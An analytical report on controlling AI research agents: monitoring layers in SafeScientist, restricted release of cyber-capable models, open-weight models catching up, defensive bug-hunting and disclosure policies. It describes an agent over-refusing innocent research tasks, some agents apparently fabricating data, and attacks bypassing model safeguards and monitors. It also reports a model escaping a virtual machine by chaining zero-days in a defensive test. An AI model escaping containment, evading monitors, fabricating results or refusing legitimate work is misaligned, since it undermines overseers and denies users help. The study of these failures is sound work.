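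In this kind of review, a named scientist can explain the purpose of an experiment and answers for it afterwards. It suits research agents poorly because an agent can propose many experiments and change its plan after each result. Reviewing only the original proposal would miss the later changes, but reviewing every change would remove most of the agent's speed advantage.

Funding conditions also constrain private companies less. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences, an American start-up, has raised roughly half a billion dollars to build robotic laboratories. They find that existing policy does not address the dual-use concerns about combining capable models with laboratories that people can operate remotely. Model developers can respond faster than a government committee, but they usually see only what happens on their own systems, so neither is a good substitute for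 the other.

### What SafeScientist measured

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests some of these controls in a research agent with four layers of monitoring. The first layer screens the user's request with two separate programs and rejects it if either flags it. The second monitors the discussion in which several agents develop a research idea, the third monitors how the system uses scientific tools, and the fourth reviews the finished paper for ethical problems. According to the paper's comparison, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses, screened requests and had an ethics review but did not monitor agent discussions or tool use.

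The team also built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of 240 risky tasks, 40 each in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. The tasks in each field are divided equally among four kinds of risk: a user who openly wants to cause harm, a user who hides that aim, an innocent request that could have bad consequences, and a neutral task that is dangerous to carry out. Language models helped find and draft the tasks, and human experts filtered and corrected them. Another 120 tasks test the safe use of 30 simulated scientific tools.

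Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improved safety by about 35 percent without lowering the quality of the research. The 35 percent is an increase in the average safety score that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the output, not a reduction in the number of dangerous results. On 20 biology tasks, the average rose from 2.45 out of 5 for two earlier research agents to 3.30 for SafeScientist without its request screening. For this comparison, the systems reviewed literature and wrote papers but ran no experiments. The quality scores did hold up, but they were only about 2 out of 5 for every system.

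Adding one of the request-screening programs raised the safety score to a near-perfect 4.83, but only because this version refused more tasks. The researchers automatically gave each refusal 5 points, and it refused 90 percent of the tasks. With 18 refusals at 5 points each, the two tasks it accepted must have averaged 3.3, the same as before.

Whether that is a good result depends on what the system refused. Half of the benchmark's biology tasks involve no harmful intent, so a random selection of 20 should include about ten of those. The system accepted only two tasks in total. It therefore almost certainly refused several users with innocent aims, and the scoring rewarded those refusals. Some of those tasks may still have been too dangerous to help with, but the test could not measure needless refusals because it included no ordinary, safe research.

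The other tests better show how the layers perform under attack. With both screening programs running, the system rejected 87 percent of undisguised risky requests and 54 percent of those using the most effective of the seven disguises. When another agent gave malicious instructions during tool use, monitoring increased the share of safe actions from 5.8 to 47.5 percent, but more than half were still unsafe. Even with a well-meaning user, only 50 percent of the monitored system's actions were safe.

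These results are for models that are now quite old. A late-2026 monitor would probably do better, but the people trying to get past it would have better models too. The study supports using several checks, since the combined screening programs did better than either one alone on every kind of attack. It gives little support to the idea that such checks don't hinder honest researchers.

### Restricted release in 2026

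The biggest trials of restriction so far have been in computer security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, and instead gave it to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company expected other developers to produce similar models before long and wanted defenders to have a head start, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's behalf (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

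In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the general version, Claude Fable 5, came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is less restrictive than a refusal, because a user who asks about a sensitive subject still gets an answer from the weaker model.

Anthropic and OpenAI now require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration lets a company offer these organisations a model that answers more freely than a public model safely could. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive.

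Approved users can pass their access on to others, which weakens verification. The British authorities have already found attackers using access bought from illegal resellers. A company can end this access by closing the account once it notices.

Supporters of restriction see registration as the answer to the complaint that safeguards get in the way of legitimate researchers. Someone who defends networks or studies pathogens can prove who they are and then ask what they need to. But this works much better for a large organisation than for an unpaid maintainer or a small laboratory. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that when the Chinese company Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, and not be controlled by a few companies with closed models. A verification programme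 could include such developers and teams, but somebody would have to pay for checking them.

A related objection is that nobody can reliably tell which research is too dangerous. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* that AI judges agreed closely on how harmful research proposals were but disagreed strongly in their overall assessments of dual-use risk. They concluded that human evaluation is essential. This is a good reason not to let an automatic filter make the final decision, but a weaker reason to have no filter, because a filter can reject plainly harmful proposals and refer doubtful ones to a person.

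### When open models catch up

The hardest objection to answer is that restrictions on one model matter little once anyone can download another that is nearly as good. The clearest case so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. When Z.ai then released the weights to everybody, less than five months had passed since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

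GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test of building exploits, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai had added safeguards to its model, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the view that powerful models should stay closed, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

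A more basic problem, independent of Anthropic's tests, is that a developer cannot screen requests or shut down accounts once people have downloaded its model. A company that runs a closed model can do both. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to Newsroom America's October 2026 report on the dispute over open models. Even much better safeguards on GLM-5.3 might therefore have given only limited protection.

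The gap between open and closed models also seems to be narrowing. Before GLM-5.3 came out, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, judging its security abilities on release in June to be comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

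A few months is a substantial gap when models improve this fast. At the institute's February estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle security tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the best models can handle. This conversion is rough because it combines two different measurements, but it suggests that an attacker using an open model has a noticeably weaker tool than the best restricted model, and will have today's restricted abilities before long.

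Some people doubt that the abilities are as dangerous as Anthropic fears. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. It is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. The NCSC has already seen attackers use cheap open models, though mostly in attacks that were easy to prevent.

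### What a few months are worth

A delay is valuable mainly for what people do with it. In software, defenders can use the time to find and repair vulnerabilities, and those using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. A patch that users install during the delay still protects them after a comparable open model arrives, but the delay only postpones attacks on flaws that stay unrepaired.

Restricting access to the most advanced models harms the defenders who are left out, because they face the same attackers as everyone else but have to wait for better tools. It is unclear how much it harms them, since researchers could already find many of the same flaws without those models, as Axios reported in June. That reduces the harm to honest researchers, but it also makes the restriction less protective, because attackers could presumably find those flaws too. A short delay still looks worthwhile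 for a model that is clearly ahead of what attackers have, provided that the people who maintain important software get early access. It is much harder to justify for a model barely better than one anybody can download.

Biology differs from software because nobody can patch the human body, and five months is too short to develop and distribute defences against most new threats. Restricting a model for that long would do little good if an open model with the same dangerous knowledge then appeared. Controls on models would give lasting protection only if every capable developer kept that knowledge out, so the least cautious developer would again decide for the rest. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, can keep working after the models have spread, as long as DNA manufacturers take part.

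## The case for directing research agents toward defence

People who want to direct research agents toward defence care mostly about how defenders use the time that a restriction gives them. They expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever any one company decides, so they want those who get the best agents first to use them to find and remove weaknesses before attackers catch up. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) calls this opportunity a "defender's window" and warns that it is narrowing.

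### Getting protection ahead of danger

The argument is a version of differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, but that people may be able to change what arrives before it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into advice for governments, funders and companies. It takes climate policy as its model, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from dirtier ones. It suggests delaying technologies that increase a risk while advancing defences, safety measures and less risky substitutes. In software, a patch is a defence, and a programming language that rules out common memory errors can be a less risky substitute for one that allows them.

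This approach requires foreseeing what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. The approach is hard to apply to research agents because the same agent can find flaws for a defender or an attacker, so there is no separate protective technology to speed up. A developer can only influence who uses the agent first and what they use it for. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* accordingly describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a "differential access program".

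Directing research agents toward defence works only if defenders have a long enough lead over attackers to act on what the agents find. The weaknesses must also be fixable, which is true of most software flaws but not of the human body's vulnerability to a new virus. And the supply of flaws must be finite, or at least refill slowly. Otherwise, defenders could keep removing flaws without making an attacker's search any harder.

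Some invented numbers show why refilling matters. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, its developers remove 30 percent of the remaining flaws each year, and new code adds 10. The total falls quickly at first and then levels off at about 33, where removals equal additions. If developers remove a share r of the flaws each year and add a new ones, the total settles at

$$S = \frac{a}{r}$$

If agents double the removal rate to 60 percent, the total settles at about 17. But if developers also use AI to write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the total goes back to 33.

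### The Firefox collaboration

The best-documented early trial of the defensive approach began as an attempt to build a harder test. By late 2025, Claude could solve nearly every task in a standard test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team then collected past flaws from Firefox, a heavily tested web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have seen some in its training data, so the team asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

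Claude started with the part of the browser that runs code from websites. After twenty minutes it reported a memory flaw that could let an attacker overwrite data. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw and sent Mozilla, the browser's developer, a description and a patch Claude had written. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, even crashes they weren't sure mattered for security.

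Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team submitted 112 reports. Over two weeks, Claude found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

Mozilla's engineers began making fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. They checked the findings, issued 22 CVE records (entries in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) and fixed all 22 flaws. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148. The other 90 reports concerned less serious bugs, most of which Mozilla has also fixed. Some were the kind developers traditionally find by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. But Claude also found types of logic error that fuzzing had missed. Mozilla has since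 started using AI analysis in its own security work.

Mozilla had received many poor AI-written reports before and was sceptical of them. These ones were useful because each came with a small test case that let Mozilla's engineers reproduce the problem quickly. Mozilla also had a professional security team ready to act, which many open-source projects lack.

The Anthropic team then tested whether Claude could exploit the flaws it had found. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, Claude produced a working exploit for only two flaws, and those worked only because the test environment lacked some of the browser's normal protections. An agent that is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them is nearly ideal for defenders, but Ben Asher and colleagues warned in March that the gap was unlikely to last long. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was far better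 at writing exploits.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

Project Glasswing applied the same approach to much more software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and other technology companies, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Before the launch, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

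Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

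Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91 percent were real vulnerabilities, but agreed that only 62 percent were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That is still a large number, but a maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would often have worked on the wrong problem first.

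In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since 6 October it has run a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and the Glasswing members are moving into one of those levels.

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, as IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reported. It combines OpenAI's models with Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in code and drafts repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mainly for defenders with small budgets,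 such as water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers.

Patch the Planet, part of Daybreak, is meant to avoid overwhelming volunteers with reports. OpenAI pays engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits and other researchers to work with maintainers, check the agents' findings and write patches. In the first week they covered 19 open-source projects and proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which the maintainers had already accepted, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). In one project, GPT-5.5-Cyber was told only to find remotely exploitable flaws, and it built a complete fuzzing laboratory in under a day. The firm estimates that this would have taken one of its specialists two or three weeks.

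By November the programme had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had paid for an audit the year before and many people had since run AI tools on it. The reports were also better than any others the project had received that year. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the model and how much to the engineers, but maintainers benefit either way.

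### Defensive research on AI and biology

The same reasoning applies to AI models, whose safeguards also have weaknesses that someone could look for early. Zochi's paper showed that an agent can find a new way around the safeguards of several language models. Trail of Bits has shown that an agent can also find flaws in the barriers meant to contain agents. Its engineers asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use to isolate agents from real systems. The model escaped three times, and the third time it found three zero-days by itself and combined them into a working exploit.

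That experiment is a good example of defensive safety research, because many plans for controlling research agents depend on such barriers. It is much better to learn of the weakness from a test than from an agent that escapes during ordinary work. The barrier is also normal software, so its developers can patch it, which is easier than removing a weakness in a language model's own behaviour.

Using agents to improve biological screening remains largely a proposal. An agent could look for dangerous DNA orders that a manufacturer's software fails to flag, so the manufacturer could fix the gaps. Sandbrink and colleagues thought synthetic biology was one of the most promising fields for their approach. But although an agent can quickly check whether the software flags a sequence, finding out whether an altered sequence is still dangerous may require hazardous laboratory work. The search would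 also produce a list of orders likely to get past the screening.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is even harder to hand over to agents. Agents can run many experiments on models and look for signs of deception or other bad behaviour, but the results are hard to judge because no simple test shows whether a model has the right aims. Some earlier agents apparently made up data in ordinary research. A false report that a model is safe could do more harm than no report, especially if the agent has the same blind spots as the model it is studying. These problems don't make the work a bad idea, but success at finding software flaws is weak evidence that agents will do it well.

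### How much of a lead defenders had

Mythos Preview may not have been much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. On these, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. But nobody had a comparably good test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, so Epoch AI had to look at what companies reported.

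Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The new model may explain only part of this increase, because Glasswing also brought up to $100 million in computing credits, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on older models. One security start-up reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that older models could have found more flaws than they had been used to find.

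The result for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage probably came more from fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity than from finding flaws that other models could not.

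For a company defending its own software, it hardly matters whether flaws were found because of the new model or the extra money, as long as somebody fixes them. The distinction matters more for the claim that defenders have a lead. If older models could find most of the same flaws given enough money, a well-funded attacker could use them to do the same. Defenders would still have been ahead in organised effort, and perhaps in turning flaws into exploits, but their lead in finding flaws would have been smaller.

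The lead was also short. By 14 May, outside tests suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI later pointed out that some comparisons between Mythos Preview and the ordinary GPT-5.5 had used an early, weaker version of Anthropic's model. OpenAI also limited its specialised model to approved users, so that model did not end the defenders' lead as an open one would. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, but in less than three months Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model that came close on one exploit test.

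Even a short lead can be useful to defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the end of April, four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. In late June, however, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for urgent action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that they no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities away from malicious users.

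### What outsiders could check

Early public records contained little evidence of Glasswing's success. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of those, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, and the rest concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related products. Most of the 40 were for Firefox, including the 22 published in February, before Glasswing existed. Only one, for the operating system FreeBSD, could be explicitly tied to the project.

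VulnCheck's low count in April is a poor measure of what the project had found. VulnCheck made it about a week after the launch, when most of the findings were still secret because finders usually wait for a patch before publishing. CVE records also have no standard way to credit an AI model or a project. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that 88 of Anthropic's open-source findings had a CVE record or a similar public notice by 22 May.

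In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, and the outside firms' review gives its open-source figures some support. But the partners' total of more than 10,000 flaws has no comparable public breakdown. It would help to publish how many flaws each partner found and fixed and how much the search cost, since these figures would be of little use to an attacker.

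### Whether the flaws run out

Mozilla is the most optimistic of the partners. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can find everything a human expert can, defenders can find those flaws cheaply too. Mozilla had seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to continue, since people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it, and it concludes that "the defects are finite."

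That may be true, but nobody knows how many there are. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and within two months a better model found 271 more. One generation of models evidently misses many flaws that the next can find. Differences in effort may explain some of the increase, but a more controlled test also found large differences between models. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this test, which used 21 known logic bugs (cases where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow). Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

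A model can sometimes find flaws it would otherwise miss if it is told what the software is supposed to do. When the researchers told the slightly older Mythos 5 which rule each program was supposed to follow, its best method found all 21 flaws. Maintainers could therefore help defensive agents by writing down what their software should and should not do. Trail of Bits likewise found that one project's security documentation greatly reduced false alarms.

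Mythos Preview's disappointing result on curl is encouraging for defenders, because it suggests that a heavily searched program can run low on flaws that current models can find. But the next model may find more, so defenders will probably have to repeat the search with each generation and get each new model before attackers do.

The other difficulty is that new code adds new flaws. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs might multiply faster than agents can find them. But agents can also check code before its release, as many Glasswing partners already do with Mythos Preview. In the invented example above, that would reduce the number of flaws added each year, which helps as much as removing old ones faster.

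### Searching for flaws also helps attackers

A defensive search produces a list of weaknesses that an attacker could use. On 22 May, Anthropic held 827 confirmed vulnerabilities, rated high or critical, that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. Anyone who stole that list would have gained months of expert work. For some earlier findings, the company published cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that let it prove later what it knew without revealing the details at the time. The hashes help with accountability, but they do not protect the list from theft.

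Developers can't easily build an agent that is good at defence but useless for attack. Maintainers trust reports that include a working demonstration of the flaw, and a demonstration is often a large part of an exploit. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since it can use them to check whether a suspected flaw is real before maintainers spend time on it.

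Supporters of defensive research reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and that leaving them alone protects nobody if attackers are likely to find them anyway. This argument is strong for popular software that many people search with similar models. It is weaker for an obscure flaw that nobody else would have found for years, because finding it creates a risk that lasts until somebody repairs it.

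A sensible response is to search for weaknesses only as fast as people can fix them. Companies that scan their own code can do this fairly easily. For open-source projects, Patch the Planet first agrees priorities with the maintainers and supplies engineers to write the patches. This seems safer than sending volunteers thousands of reports.

Defenders can also remove some flaws without finding them individually. Mozilla has rewritten parts of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. This approach creates no list of vulnerabilities that someone could steal. But Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw, and Mozilla says it cannot stop its other work to rewrite decades of older code. Anthropic suggests that models like Mythos Preview could do some of this rewriting. If they can do it without introducing new errors, that would be closer to the substitutes Sandbrink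 and colleagues had in mind than finding individual bugs ever faster.

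## The case for coordinated disclosure

Research agents often find flaws in other people's software, and the finder then has to decide whom to tell. If the finder stays silent, the maker cannot repair the flaw, and users remain exposed to anyone else who discovers it. If the finder publishes immediately, careful users can protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature, but attackers learn of a weakness that has no patch yet. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes.

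Coordinated disclosure is difficult when the maker doesn't act. Repairs cost money and bring in no new customers, so a maker that expects the finder to wait forever has little reason to hurry. Most finders therefore set a deadline, which gives the maker time to fix the weakness and a reason to start. They state the date in their first message and publish on that date even if there is no patch.

The finder has to enforce a deadline now and then, or makers will stop believing in it. Enforcing it puts users at greater risk, although they did nothing to cause the delay. Supporters accept this because they expect that few makers will miss the deadline and many will work faster to meet it.

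### From full disclosure to deadlines

The dispute over how to disclose flaws is much older than AI research agents. In 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, the US government funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff collected reports of flaws and passed them to software makers. Many researchers came to believe that makers ignored private reports. From 1993 they posted flaws on a public mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working exploits, a practice known as full disclosure. This put pressure on makers to fix the flaws, but attackers could read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed published exploits for helping attackers write several damaging worms.

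CERT/CC had adopted a compromise the year before. It would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Two international standards later set out the procedure in more detail, but neither imposes a common deadline. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how a maker investigates and repairs a flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how the maker receives reports and informs users.

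Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for zero-days in widely used products since 2014, helped to make 90 days the usual period. Google's researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting makers choose the timetable, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. (The team calls this older approach "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", but most people now use the term for policies with deadlines as well.)

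The team's record since then is the best evidence that deadlines work. Between February 2015 and July 2025 it handled 1,927 reports under a 90-day deadline with a possible 14-day extension. Makers fixed 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Of the 298 flaws still open on day 90, makers fixed 80 percent in the next two weeks. If they were simply slow, so many fixes would be unlikely to fall in that period, which suggests that many makers plan their work around the deadline.

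This doesn't prove that a deadline would work equally well for everyone. Google Project Zero mostly deals with makers that have professional security teams, whereas an unpaid volunteer may not have the time, however strong the incentive. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

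Since 2021 the team has followed a "90+30" rule. If the maker releases a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. But a patch often has to pass through several companies before it reaches users. A chip maker may fix its code and send the fix to a phone maker, which then has to add it to its own software. Tim Willis of Project Zero calls the delay before the second company adopts the fix the "upstream patch gap".

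In July 2025 the team began a trial meant to shorten this gap. It publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding vulnerabilities, joined the trial. Willis expected the announcements to alert companies that depend on the product without materially helping attackers, since they contain no technical details.

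That was a reasonable judgment in 2025, but it looks weaker now. The announcement creates a small risk by drawing attention to the named product, because someone can use a capable agent to search that product for the flaw before the patch arrives. For a product as popular as a phone operating system, the announcement probably changes little, since attackers already search it constantly. It could matter much more for an obscure component that few people had thought to examine.

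### One flaw from candidate to publication

To return to the invented image program with its single volunteer maintainer, suppose that in 2027 an agent run by Anthropic notices the flaw that reveals private files. The flaw is still only a candidate, because the agent may have misread the code.

The agent next tries to reproduce the problem by building a small test image, opening it in an isolated copy of the program and checking whether the files appear. A good report lets the maintainer repeat this quickly. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists what the company usually sends, including the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, where feasible, a ready-made copy of the test environment.

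A human researcher then repeats the test and checks whether the flaw could matter in ordinary use. If an image reveals files only when someone has switched off the program's normal protections, the flaw may be a bug but is hardly an emergency. This check saves maintainers a lot of work. The security team for the PHP programming language, for example, has dealt with more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

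Severity comes next. People commonly score it from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as high and 9 or more as critical. The rating affects the deadline at Anthropic. When the company and the maintainer disagree about the rating, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's judgment. This is sensible because outside reviewers have lowered many of its model's high ratings.

Suppose the flaw is high severity, and Anthropic sends the private report on 1 March. Such a report can frighten a volunteer who has never received one. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures volunteers that "a report is not a breach" but a head start. If the volunteer hasn't replied by 16 March, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. Its deadline is 31 March, or 14 April if the volunteer is making progress and asks for an extension.

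Anthropic may include a suggested patch, but the volunteer still has to check that it removes the cause without breaking anything else. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. If the volunteer releases a good patch on 20 March, an advisory goes out with it, which is a public notice of which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and how to update. Anthropic would then normally publish the full technical details on 19 April.

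Those last 30 days give less protection than they seem to. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and work out what the volunteer repaired, so Google Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure. Agents can compare versions faster. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that they can also turn such clues into working exploits, which weakens the idea of keeping flaws secret (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

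### How the companies' rules differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all first report flaws privately, but they differ on how long to wait before making them public. The Anthropic column below is based on the company's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
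|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 days for others | No fixed deadline | 90 days |
| Extensions | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and possibly longer for exceptionally complex repairs | None needed without a deadline | 14 days if the maker commits to releasing a patch in that time |
| Active exploitation | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without the maker's consent, with no set number of days | 7 days |
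| Human review | A researcher generally confirms each finding | A security engineer reviews each automated finding | No separate rule for AI findings |
| Labelling as AI-found | Labels these reports clearly | May credit a system or agent | Big Sleep has its own public tracker |
| Pacing | Tries to agree a pace before sending many reports to one project | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Technical details | Generally 30 days after a patch | Usually only with the maker's consent | 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline, otherwise at the deadline |

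Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines on 16 November 2026 in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, it allows 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, instead of 90 days for both. It will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30, and will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting has not changed. Earlier reports keep their old deadlines.

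Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm assumed that people write patches at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It says neither assumption still holds, because models can now help write patches and it sees others independently discover the same flaws more often. If attackers will probably find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for longer mainly protects the maker from embarrassment.

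OpenAI also expected AI to find more flaws, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI would leave its disclosure timelines open-ended because its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. OpenAI can still publish without the maker's consent in some circumstances, such as when the maker doesn't respond or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

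Both arguments are plausible, and which is right depends on the flaw. A missing check in an image program may take an afternoon to repair, so Anthropic's deadline seems generous, but a flaw in the design of a communication standard may require many companies to change their products together. Anthropic says it will agree a timetable with the maker when a repair requires changing a specification or updating critical infrastructure. OpenAI's explanation dates from June 2025, when models were much worse at writing exploits, so it is weak evidence of what the company would choose today.

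Even with better models, open-ended timing puts less pressure on a maker than a deadline would, because the maker cannot know when OpenAI will go public. OpenAI could reduce this problem and keep its flexibility by stating an expected disclosure date in each report.

But a disclosure deadline helps only if the finder enforces it. Anthropic admitted in November that it had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. It may have had good reasons to wait in each case. Still, software makers will learn more from what Anthropic does when a 30-day deadline passes than from the length of the deadline.

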